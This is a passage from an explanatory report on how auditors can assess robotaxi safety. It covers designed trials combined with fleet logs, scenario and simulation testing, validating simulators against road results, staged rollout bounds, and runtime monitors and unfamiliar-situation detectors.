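Here d(s,a) is the share of time that the new version would spend in situation s taking action a, and q(s,a) is the corresponding share of the logs and trials combined. Both shares give more weight to the early part of a run. Ψ is at least 1, and equals 1 when the two sets of shares are identical. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/n, where n is the number of runs. The same guarantee therefore requires five times as many runs when Ψ is 5 as when Ψ is 1.

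A single situation that is rare in the logs can dominate the measure. If the new version spends 2% of its time in a situation that fills 0.01% of the logs, that situation contributes 0.02² / 0.0001 = 4. Adding more logs from the old version would not change this. If trials make up 10% of the data and spend 5% of their time in the situation, its share of the data rises to 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%, and its contribution falls to about 0.08. If the trials simply ran the new version, they would spend 2% of their time there, and the contribution would fall to about 0.19.

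A car can't appear in the middle of a junction, so trials also have to be physically possible. Li, Bi and Ding express this as a balance for each situation:

Σₐ x(s,a) = (1 − γ) · d₀(s) + γ · Σ x(s′,a′) · P(s | s′,a′).

The left side is the share of trial time spent in s. On the right, d₀(s) is the chance that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the chance that action a′ in situation s′ leads to s. The second sum covers all earlier situations and actions, and γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count less. A plan for testing short gaps must therefore include the time spent driving up to the junction. Any plan that satisfies the balance corresponds to a policy a car could follow, and standard software can find the plan with the smallest Ψ.

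The auditor doesn't know P or d at the start, so the method works in rounds, three in the experiments:

1. Use all the data so far to estimate which situations follow from each action.
2. Combine this with the new version's action probabilities to predict where it will spend its time.
3. Find the possible plan that reduces the mismatch most, and turn it into a trial policy.
4. Run about a third of the trials and add the results to the data.

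After the last round, the auditor calculates the weighted average over all logs and trials.

Even the best plan may leave some mismatch. If trials make up a share α of all runs, the smallest achievable Ψ lies between 1 and 1/α, so with 10% trials it is at most 10. It reaches 1 only if the old logs don't greatly over-represent any situation. Suppose the old version spent 30% of its time on motorways and the new one would spend 10%. With 10% trials, motorways will still make up at least 27% of the data, even if no trial takes place on one.

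### Results in two games and a driving simulator

Li, Bi and Ding tested the method on three tasks, repeating each experiment 30 or 50 times. They compared it with using logs alone, with partly or wholly random trials, and with trials that ran the new version itself. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square error) of the estimated score for one budget in each task.

| Task | Logged runs | Trials | Logs alone | Random trials | Running the new version | Designed trials |
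|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

Gridworld is a board of 15 squares with a wall between the start and the goal. The old policy drifts left and rarely gets past the wall, while the new one heads for the goal. The estimate from logs alone is off by 2.97, which makes it practically useless because the new policy's true score is 3.02. Adding five designed trials cut the error by about 90%.

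In LunarLander, a game about landing a rocket, the old policy was trained to fly the rocket. The new policy is identical except that, near the ground, it fires a side engine with a probability of 20%, much like a software update that changes one behaviour. The new policy's true score is about 14, so the error of 5.3 with designed trials is still large. With logs alone, the error rose from 11.0 to 12.5 when the number of logged runs increased from 1,000 to 5,000.

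The driving test used scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. The logs came from the recorded drivers, and the new policy was a program trained by trial and error. The score was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. With logs alone, the error stayed at about 0.038 when the number of runs doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. Adding 50 designed trials reduced it by 70%.

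The paper calls this a real-world case study, but the trials took place in the Waymax simulator. The other road users probably repeated their recorded movements, as in Charraut and colleagues' standard set-up. If so, some of the penalties may have arisen because other vehicles did not react to the car. The trained program may also differ more from human drivers than one software release differs from the next, which would make the benefit of trials look larger than a robotaxi company should expect.

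Designed trials help most when the auditor can run only a few trials. With 200 driving trials, the error was 0.0139 for designed trials and 0.0144 for running the new version. With 500 logged runs and 100 trials, running the new version had the slightly lower error, 0.0155 against 0.0172, though chance could explain the difference. An auditor who can run hundreds of trials may therefore prefer to run the new version, which is easier to explain and lets the auditor observe the software under audit directly.

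### What the auditor needs

The method assumes that the auditor knows how likely the new version is to take each action in each situation. A company could supply these probabilities, or let the auditor run the software on any situation and record its choices. An outside researcher who can only watch the cars in traffic has neither the probabilities nor access to the software.

This method depends on a usable description of situations. The driving study described each moment with 12 features and sorted the moments into 40 groups. If a group mixes easy and dangerous situations, the weighted average can be wrong however many trials the auditor runs. If the description leaves out a feature, such as tram tracks, the auditor can't tell from the groups whether the logs cover it. The trials must also have the same starting conditions and surroundings as the logs, so an auditor can't combine logs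 from City A with trials in City B in this way.

The trial policy steers the system toward situations with little data and chooses among actions at random. This is harmless in a game, but a regulator would have good reason to forbid it on a public street. On a test track, other road users would behave differently, which breaks the assumption that trials and logs share the same surroundings. Results from a simulator also depend on how realistic it is.

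Even with all three, the method estimates an average score, and Li, Bi and Ding leave the worst outcomes to future work. Reducing the mismatch also doesn't make rare harms easier to observe. Fifty driving trials of eight seconds each total less than seven minutes, while the invented service has one injury crash about every 650,000 miles in City A. Trials on this scale are better suited to measuring more frequent events, such as hard braking or leaving the lane. The auditor then needs separate evidence of how those events relate to injuries.

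## Scenario tests and simulation

Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving, so engineers also stage them. In a scenario test, they set up a situation on a track or in a simulator and check what the car does. Auditors have to establish how far good results in these tests carry over to ordinary driving.

### From a description to a single run

A scenario describes a traffic situation over time, including the road, the weather and what other road users do. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. The table shows a cut-in at each level, with invented values.

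| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary words | A car in the next lane moves in front of the robotaxi |
| Abstract | The same description in a form that a program can read | Two lanes, two vehicles, one lane change |
| Logical | A range for each quantity that can vary | Gap of 2 to 40 metres, other car up to 12 metres a second slower |
| Concrete | One value for each quantity | Gap of 10 metres, other car 5 metres a second slower |

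Engineers can run only concrete scenarios, so they have to pick values from the ranges. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders could apply to any company's car. Because the tester can't control the speed of the car under test, the other vehicle gets into position relative to it, then changes lane at a constant speed without reacting to the car. The initial gap and difference in speed then define the whole test.

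Those two values also determine how hard the test is. If the robotaxi is v metres a second faster and the gap is d metres, it has to brake at a rate of at least v²/(2d), assuming it starts braking at once. With a gap of 10 metres and a difference of 5 metres a second, that is a gentle 1.25 m/s². Doubling the difference in speed raises it to 5 m/s², which is hard braking.

For the trial in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from public recordings. They compared the braking each possible test requires with the braking of human drivers. They dropped the easiest cases and those that require harder braking than any recorded driver managed, then concentrated the tests among the hardest of the remaining cases. They ran each of the resulting 36 cut-in tests three times. A collision in any run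 meant that the car had failed to show it could handle cut-ins.

Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to a pass, which was 95% in the trial. They assume that a car that passes one test will probably pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly for harder tests. In the cut-in example, they assign zero probability to a hidden failure near a passed test. The stated confidence is only as reliable as this assumption, and one of the faults they later found contradicts it.

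### Where scenarios come from

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how driving simulation differs from reality. Researchers generated test cases in simulation in 157 of the studies, reconstructed real events in 73, replayed recordings in 63, and used manually predefined cases in 37. Some studies used several of these methods.

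Crash records show which situations hurt people. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills linked to crash types that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. But crash records mostly describe human drivers, and software can fail where people rarely do. Part I cites a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a list of unusual scenarios could miss most of them.

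Experts can add situations that have not yet caused a crash, provided they have seen or can imagine them. Fleet logs supply realistic detail, but only for situations that earlier releases encountered. In an automated search, a program varies the quantities in a logical scenario and moves towards values that bring the car closer to a collision. It can find combinations that no engineer would have tried, but it can't vary something the scenario leaves out, such as a tram in a scenario that includes only the speed and spacing of cars.

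A failure is easier to interpret if auditors also test the system on a matching familiar scenario. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving, pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic. If the car fails only on the unfamiliar route, the difference between the two routes is the likely cause.

### What a pass rate leaves open

Suppose the invented robotaxi company tests its software on 100 logical scenarios and it passes 98. The pass rate would be the same whether the two failed scenarios made up 0.01% or 20% of the situations the cars encounter in City B.

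Zhao and colleagues argue that engineers can't use coverage to decide when to stop testing. As with the categories for driving data, the result depends on where someone draws the boundaries. A company that divides the gap into 5-metre bands can reach full coverage with a tenth of the tests that 0.5-metre bands would require. Full coverage also doesn't measure the remaining risk, because it reflects which situations the engineers tried, not how often the car will fail in service.

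To express that risk, Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario (pfs). It is the chance that the car fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from real operation. Like the formula for the overall failure rate, it weights the chance of failure in each logical scenario, θᵢ, by that scenario's share of real encounters, pᵢ:

pfs = Σ pᵢ · θᵢ.

An auditor can therefore use scenario tests to estimate risk if they also know the shares pᵢ, and if the concrete cases within each logical scenario are either typical or weighted to correct for being unusually hard. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or anything else the assessor chooses.

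Finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

They then compare two ways of spending the same number of tests, t. Random testing, like ordinary driving, draws scenarios as often as they occur in service. Scenario testing assigns tᵢ tests to each logical scenario, where each test has a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault. If the software has a single fault with a pfs of q, and engineers repair it once they find it, the expected pfs afterwards is

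q(1 − q)ᵗ for random testing, and q · Π(1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ for scenario testing.

If the fault is spread evenly over all kinds of scenario, scenario testing is better only when its tests reveal the fault more often than random ones do. A fault confined to one kind of scenario gives a more interesting result. Take 10,000 tests, 100 kinds of scenario with 100 tests each, and a fault that affects 2% of the cases of one kind:

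| Share of real encounters that are of the affected kind | Chance that random testing finds the fault | Chance that scenario testing finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 87% |
| 1% | 86% | 87% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 87% |

Scenario testing is far better at finding the fault when the affected kind is rare, and random testing is better when it is common. They do equally well when the kind's share is 1%, which is one over the number of kinds. Even a 13% chance of missing the common fault leaves an expected pfs of about 0.027%, 13 times the pfs of the rare fault before any testing.

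Zhao and colleagues offer these models as proofs of concept. Each repair in the models removes the fault completely and introduces no new one, which is optimistic for software that engineers repair by retraining. The models still give an auditor a reason to ask how many tests a company ran for each kind of scenario and how common that kind is on the streets where the system will operate.

### Making rare events common

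The weights that correct old logs also correct results from simulated traffic in which engineers have made dangerous events more frequent. This method is called importance sampling.

Suppose one simulated trip in a million ends in a crash. The relative error in the estimated crash rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of crashes observed. To get an error of 10%, engineers need to observe 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million ordinary simulated trips.

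Now suppose they change the simulated traffic so that one run in 100 ends in a crash. They get 100 crashes from only 10,000 runs. If the change makes every kind of crash 10,000 times as likely, each crash receives a weight of 1/10,000, and the estimate is

(100 × 1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million.

The engineers get the same precision with a ten-thousandth of the runs. In practice the weights are unequal, which reduces the saving. If one of the 100 crashes had as much weight as the other 99 combined, the result would be about as precise as one from four equally weighted crashes, with an error of around 50%.

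Wrong scenario weights are a worse problem than too few runs, because more runs don't correct them. If drivers in City B run red lights twice as often as the traffic model assumes, the estimated rate of red-light crashes will be half the true rate, whether the simulation is run 10,000 times or 10 billion times.

Liu and colleagues apply the method one moment at a time. A program looks for the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each manoeuvre a vehicle could make, it multiplies the manoeuvre's probability in normal traffic by the estimated chance that a crash would follow. It then makes the chosen vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves other traffic unchanged. The weight of a run is again a product of ratios, each being a manoeuvre's normal probability divided by its altered probability.

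The estimated chance of a crash comes from a model of human driving that stands in for the car under test, so the program concentrates on situations that are hard for people. Situations that people handle easily but the software handles badly may remain as rare in the accelerated test as on the road.

### An outside test of a driving system

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, combined fixed scenarios and accelerated traffic into a test that outsiders can run without knowing how the software works. Part II reports the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In the Behavioral Competency Test, the system must show the 14 chosen skills. In the Driving Intelligence Test, it drives laps among other vehicles in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track.

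Autoware showed 6 of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk and 71% of runs where an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. Some of its passes came from extreme caution. For example, it overreacted to the other vehicle in about 81% of the cut-in runs.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier version of the work, also reported 6 passes out of 14, but for a partly different set of skills:

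| Situation | 2025: cases failed | 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% of 108 |
| A car going the same way drifts into the lane | 7 of 46 | 0% of 108 |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 2.6% of 273 |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 6.7% of 120 |
| Another car turns right into its path | 39 of 72 | 2.8% of 216 |

Between the two versions, Autoware went from failing to passing in the first two situations and from passing to failing in the next two. The researchers had changed the number of test cases for three of these four situations, and other details of the tests or the software may also have changed. A company could quote "6 out of 14" for years while the situations its car can handle changed. An auditor should ask for the individual cases and for results on new cases the developers have not seen.

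In simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. This estimate comes from about 3,500 laps and was meant to demonstrate the method. It does not apply to commercial robotaxis, which run different software.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody had listed as scenarios. When another car edged slightly into its path at a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only at particular relative positions, so a car could pass tests on either side of such a position and still fail between them. The 95% confidence depends on the assumption that this cannot happen. The researchers reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it. Autoware also once stopped at a green light for a car on the crossing road, because its predictions did not account for that car's red light.

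Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users instead of making it find them with its sensors. The crash rate therefore includes crashes caused by bad decisions but none caused by failing to detect a pedestrian. The laps also covered only daytime driving in dry weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour.

The team also ran some of the tests on real cars. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road, both on robotic platforms, and passed all ten cases. Ten passes are weak evidence, because a car that failed 26% of such cases would still pass ten random ones about 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues present the track tests only as a demonstration that the method is feasible.

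Access limits how much an outsider can use this approach. Anyone can download Autoware and run it in a simulator for hundreds of hours. Without the company's help, an outsider could test a commercial robotaxi on at most a few cases on a track, which is too few to estimate a crash rate.

### Simulators that learn from recorded driving

A simulator needs a model of how other road users behave, and engineers usually build it from recorded traffic. If the recordings come from the fleet, the simulator may be missing the same cases as the training data. In the invented service, City A's logs contain only about 500 tram encounters a year. A simulator trained on them might produce a tram that looks realistic but brakes as quickly as a bus, which a real tram can't do. Software that pulled out too close in front of trams would then pass its tests for City B.

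Ordinary recordings also contain few crashes, so Liu and colleagues add human error to their traffic model. At any moment, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. They adjust how often each type of error occurs until the mix of simulated crashes matches official statistics. This adds evidence from outside the driving recordings, but it does not cover people who behave differently around a driverless car.

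The simulated traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues take the match as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because they had tuned the simulated errors to crash statistics. Predicting crashes in a town whose records were not used in the tuning would be a better check.

Newer simulators, called world models, generate the whole scene moment by moment, including what the car's cameras record. Those trained only on careful driving can make dangerous actions look safe. According to *ReSim* (2025), such models produce "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations" and fail badly when the car does something a good driver would not. If the software steers towards a parked van, for instance, the simulator might generate a narrow escape because its training data contain no collisions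 with vans. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, concludes that a simulator used to train or test software must be reliable in the situations its actions lead to, as well as accurate on logged data.

Developers try to fill these gaps with data from elsewhere. ReSim added dangerous driving from a conventional simulator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) did the same with collisions, cars leaving the road and aggressive manoeuvres. It also used a video generator to add hazards to 10,000 recorded clips, and engineers checked the results by hand. The new cases depend on the simulator's physics, what the video generator had learned and which hazards the engineers thought to request.

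The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo says most simulators in the industry are trained only on road data their makers collect. Genie 3 was first trained on a very large and varied set of videos, which Waymo says lets its engineers simulate situations its fleet has never observed, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. After further training, the model produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather or traffic with a written instruction, turn a dashcam video into a simulation, or replay a real event with the car taking a different route.

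This is probably the best available answer to the problem of missing cases. But ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements, so the lidar picture of an elephant has to be extrapolated from objects that Waymo's own sensors have recorded. Generating an elephant also doesn't show how often elephants occur, so it can't supply the shares pᵢ in the formula for pfs. Waymo's announcement shows many examples but gives no figures for how well results in the generated worlds agree with results on real roads.

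### Checking a simulator against real driving

A simulator can mislead an auditor in two ways. It creates false confidence if the car passes in simulation and would fail on the road, and it raises a false alarm if the reverse is true. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running matched tests in both settings and reporting all four combinations of results. An invented example with 1,000 matched tests shows why the full table is useful:

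| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 972 | 12 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 8 | 8 |

The simulator's result matches the road result in 980 of 1,000 cases, or 98%, but the simulator misses 12 of the 20 failures that occurred on the road. A useless simulator in which the car always passed would also match the road results in 98% of cases.

Few researchers measure agreement this way. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or what the software detected, and 96 compared how the car moved. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Sharper images may not change how the car behaves, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time.

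*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), on artificial rain in perception tests, similarly distinguishes direct from indirect evaluation. Direct evaluation compares the simulated conditions with real ones, for example artificial rain with natural rain. Indirect evaluation checks whether the system responds to both in the same way. An auditor needs indirect evaluation because the audit concerns what the car does. Realistic traffic may not be enough either. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether traffic models that score well on a standard realism benchmark are suitable for training driving software.

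Xiaomi's engineers used an indirect evaluation, testing six versions of their driving software in the generated world and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both settings for hazardous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84 respectively. The minus sign presumably means that a high score was good in one setting and bad in the other. With only six versions, the true strength of the first correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.99.

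Agreement on the order helps a company choose between versions. It doesn't show that the simulator gives the right failure rate, because a simulator that produced half the real number of errors for every version would still rank them correctly. An auditor needs the rate itself to check the invented company's claim of fewer than two injury crashes per million miles.

Zhao and colleagues propose a check on rates. The engineers choose a tolerance ε and a confidence level 1 − α, and accept the simulator if

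P(|estimate from simulation − estimate from the road| < ε) > 1 − α.

In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator's near-miss rate must be within two percentage points of the road rate, with 95% confidence. The confidence is only 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. The simulator passes after the engineers improve it and the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%).

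The engineers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. Zhao and colleagues apply this narrow range only to the simulator. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the rate on the road could be from about 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a range of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulated ones add little information about the overall rate, though they may be useful for finding faults.

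The check is much weaker for crashes. Five hundred road scenarios will normally include none, so a simulator in which cars never crashed would match their crash rate. Similar rates in simulation and on the road can also come from entirely different failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well its makers developed it, in addition to the statistical comparison.

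Several simulators may share the same errors, so agreement between them cannot replace road tests. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UNECE's guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. For City B, the company could stage tram crossings on a track with a full-size dummy, run the same crossings in the simulator, and report every disagreement. This comparison should use only recordings that neither the driving software nor the simulator was trained on.

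Such a comparison can also go out of date. If the company retrains its driving software and its simulator on the same new logs every six weeks, both sides of the comparison change. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest identifying which earlier results a change affects and repeating only those tests, but they leave it to future research to measure how many important disagreements this would miss.

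## Releasing in stages and detecting unfamiliar situations

Testing in simulators and on tracks will always leave some unsafe scenarios undiscovered. A company can limit the harm from these by putting only a few cars on the road at first, and by giving each car software that detects unfamiliar situations. Both measures also produce evidence that an auditor can check.

### From shadow running to a full service

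The invented company could open its service in City B in four stages. The last column lists what an auditor might ask for before each stage begins.

| Stage | Who controls the car | Evidence needed to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | A human driver, while the new software only makes plans | Good results in scenario tests, including tram crossings |
| Supervised operation | The software, with a trained person ready to take over | An explanation of every serious difference between the software's plans and the driver's actions |
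| Small driverless fleet | The software | Replays showing what would have happened without each takeover, and tests of the fallbacks |
| Wider service | The software, in more cars, streets and hours | Results from the small fleet that match predictions made before it started |

Shadow running can safely test whether the software detects trams at all. But it is an open-loop test, so the software's plans don't control the vehicle, and the test can't show how the software would handle the situations those plans lead to. Rare faults also take a lot of driving to find. If the software mishandles one tram in a thousand, the company needs to encounter about 3,000 trams, which takes about 3 million miles of driving in City B, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

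When a human supervisor takes over from the software, no one sees what the software would have done next. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, accounts for this. Its predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulated ones that could have followed from events in testing and earlier service. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

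California requires companies to follow a similar order. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Cars need 50,000 test miles in each of the first two phases, along with a safety case. The invented fleet of 1,000 cars drives that far in about nine hours. Software with City B's rate of 2.44 injury crashes per million miles, which is above the company's limit, would have an 89% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The mileage can reveal gross faults, but most of the evidence about injuries has to come from the safety case. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*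 (2026), so the regulator has wide discretion in judging the safety case.

Waymo's approval process also decides how a release goes into service. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that get stuck. A safety board can then approve a release with conditions. It can exclude denser fog, phase the rollout, cap the fleet's total mileage and set a separate share of that mileage for each city, as in the paper's example of two cities with different amounts of rain. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them for a disappointing release. The paper does not include the targets, so an outsider can't tell how strict they are.

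The later stages can follow one another quickly. In July 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo would remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Eight weeks later, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the company was gradually opening driverless rides to the public in three of those cities.

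### How much exposure the evidence supports

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to decide how large each stage should be. The assessor estimates how likely a car is to get through the next stage without a mishap, instead of asking whether it meets a tiny failure rate over its lifetime. The assessor also chooses what counts as a mishap, such as a fatal crash caused by the software.

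Let P be the assessor's confidence, before any driving, that the software will never cause such a mishap. Suppose the cars have since driven T miles without one, and the next stage is k times as long. If the software does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got through the first T miles anyway. The chance of a clean next stage is then

[P + (1 − P) · x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) · x].

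Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer, as in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference. That value is in the middle of the range, because very faulty software would probably have failed already and almost faultless software is unlikely to fail soon. The worst case is software that is faulty enough to fail in the next stage but has been lucky so far.

For 95% confidence in a clean next stage, Bishop and colleagues' results give these limits:

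| Confidence before any driving (P) | Longest next stage, as a multiple of the clean miles so far (k) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |

Suppose the invented company has driven 50,000 miles in City B without a fatal crash and the assessor can justify a P of 90%. Each stage can then be three times as long as all the clean driving before it:

| Clean miles so far | Limit for the next stage | Cars needed to drive it in a month | Chance of a fatal crash in the stage at a rate of 1 per 100 million miles |
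|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 36 | 0.15% |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 144 | 0.6% |
| 800,000 | 2.4 million | 576 | 2.4% |
| 3.2 million | 9.6 million | 2,304 | 9.2% |

The last column shows where the method stops working. No robotaxi is free of all fatal faults, so P is the confidence that fatal crashes are too rare to matter during the stage. If the software has fatal crashes about as often as American drivers do, that confidence is reasonable for the first two stages and doubtful for the third, and in the fourth the risk exceeds the 5% allowance. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the early period of road vehicles sold in large numbers, and for the whole life of simpler machines, such as a driverless truck in a mine.

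The starting confidence, P, largely determines the pace. The company gets from 50,000 to 3.2 million clean miles in three stages if P is 90%, but needs 23 stages if P is 50%. An auditor should therefore examine the evidence for P as closely as the mileage.

Staging also limits the damage from the tram fault. By the end of the third stage, the cars would have met about 3,200 trams and mishandled about three on average, with a 96% chance of at least one failure. If the company had opened with all 1,000 cars, it could expect about one failure a week. But most of these failures won't kill anyone, so the company would learn little from them if it counted only fatal crashes. It needs to record near misses with trams separately and stop expanding when one occurs.

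A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster than a fixed one. If the company adds cars at a constant rate, its total mileage grows with the square of time. After t years of clean driving, the allowance lasts for another (√(k + 1) − 1) · t years. If k is 3, one clean year allows three more years of driving for a fixed fleet but only one for the growing fleet. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month. The period for which the assessor has enough confidence then drops to 10 months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

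*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to new aircraft. Flight tests might provide about a thousand flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. The tests can't justify confidence in an aircraft type over its whole life, but they may justify confidence in a few aircraft over six months. The flights made in those six months then support confidence in the next six.

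The method assumes that the software and its use stay the same. The company's next release is due within six weeks, and it would interrupt the schedule above unless the company can show that the new version is no less safe. One mishap ends the allowance. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a single serious accident is a strong warning.

Miles driven in City A can provide only a little evidence that the car is safe in City B. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a car that stays in one city and moves from winter to summer, when difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%. Even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Trams are a hundred times as common in City B as in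 City A, and rainy nights are more than twice as common, so the assessor has no good reason to believe that City B is as safe.

### What monitors and detectors measure

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system while it runs and restricts or stops it when something looks wrong. In Salako and Muhammad's design, the monitor can also switch the car to a simpler fallback that brings it to a state of minimal risk. Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as braking when lidar detects an obstacle too close ahead.

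Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect because nobody can list them all. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three things a detector may look for: abnormal inputs, uncertainty in the model, and unsafe outputs. For abnormal inputs, engineers can measure how far the network's internal representation of a scene is from those of training scenes. For uncertainty, they can train several networks and measure how much their answers differ. For unsafe outputs, they can check whether a planned path is physically possible and whether it changes abruptly from one moment to the next.

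Each method produces a score, and the engineers choose a threshold above which the car reacts. Suppose 150 of 10,000 encounters in City B are unfamiliar. Scores average 0 for familiar encounters and 2 for unfamiliar ones, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False alarms | Unfamiliar encounters missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
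| 1 | 1,563 | 24 | 7% |
| 2 | 224 | 75 | 25% |
| 3 | 13 | 126 | 64% |

Researchers often summarise a detector by the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar case higher than a random familiar one. That chance is 92% here, but no threshold in the table would suit a taxi service. The cars would react needlessly in about one encounter in six at the lowest threshold, and would miss 84% of the unfamiliar encounters at the highest. An auditor should ask for both error rates at the threshold the company uses. The auditor should also ask what share of the test cases were unfamiliar, because a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar cases makes alarms look far more reliable than they will be on the road.

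The software may handle a carnival float well but misjudge an ordinary cyclist, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar situations can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that a monitor can be very good at recognising unfamiliar images and still give a false impression of safety. The monitor that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images was not necessarily the one that best caught the network's errors. An audit therefore needs to test the monitor on cases labelled by whether the system was about to fail.

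Combining detectors can catch more failures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used two to monitor robots that learned to handle objects by imitation. One looked for erratic changes between successive plans. The other used a vision-language model to judge whether the robot was making progress, which catches a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone. The vision-language model is slower and suits failures that develop over many seconds, so it would be less useful in a car approaching a tram.

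Testing a monitor requires a way to check whether its output was correct. Salako and Muhammad cite a study by Farid and colleagues, who ran a monitor on a car's traffic predictions each time the car made a plan. They then compared the predictions with what other road users did, independently of the monitor's score. This works only if the monitor doesn't intervene.

Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of one release's dangerous plans. If retraining removes mostly the obvious errors, the same monitor may catch a much smaller share of the next release's dangerous plans. The company therefore has to test the monitor again with every release.

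### Why detection needs assumptions

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, under several sets of conditions, no algorithm can learn from familiar examples to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. They add that some of those conditions may not hold in practice.

If the same image can be either familiar or unfamiliar, no detector can always classify it correctly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap.

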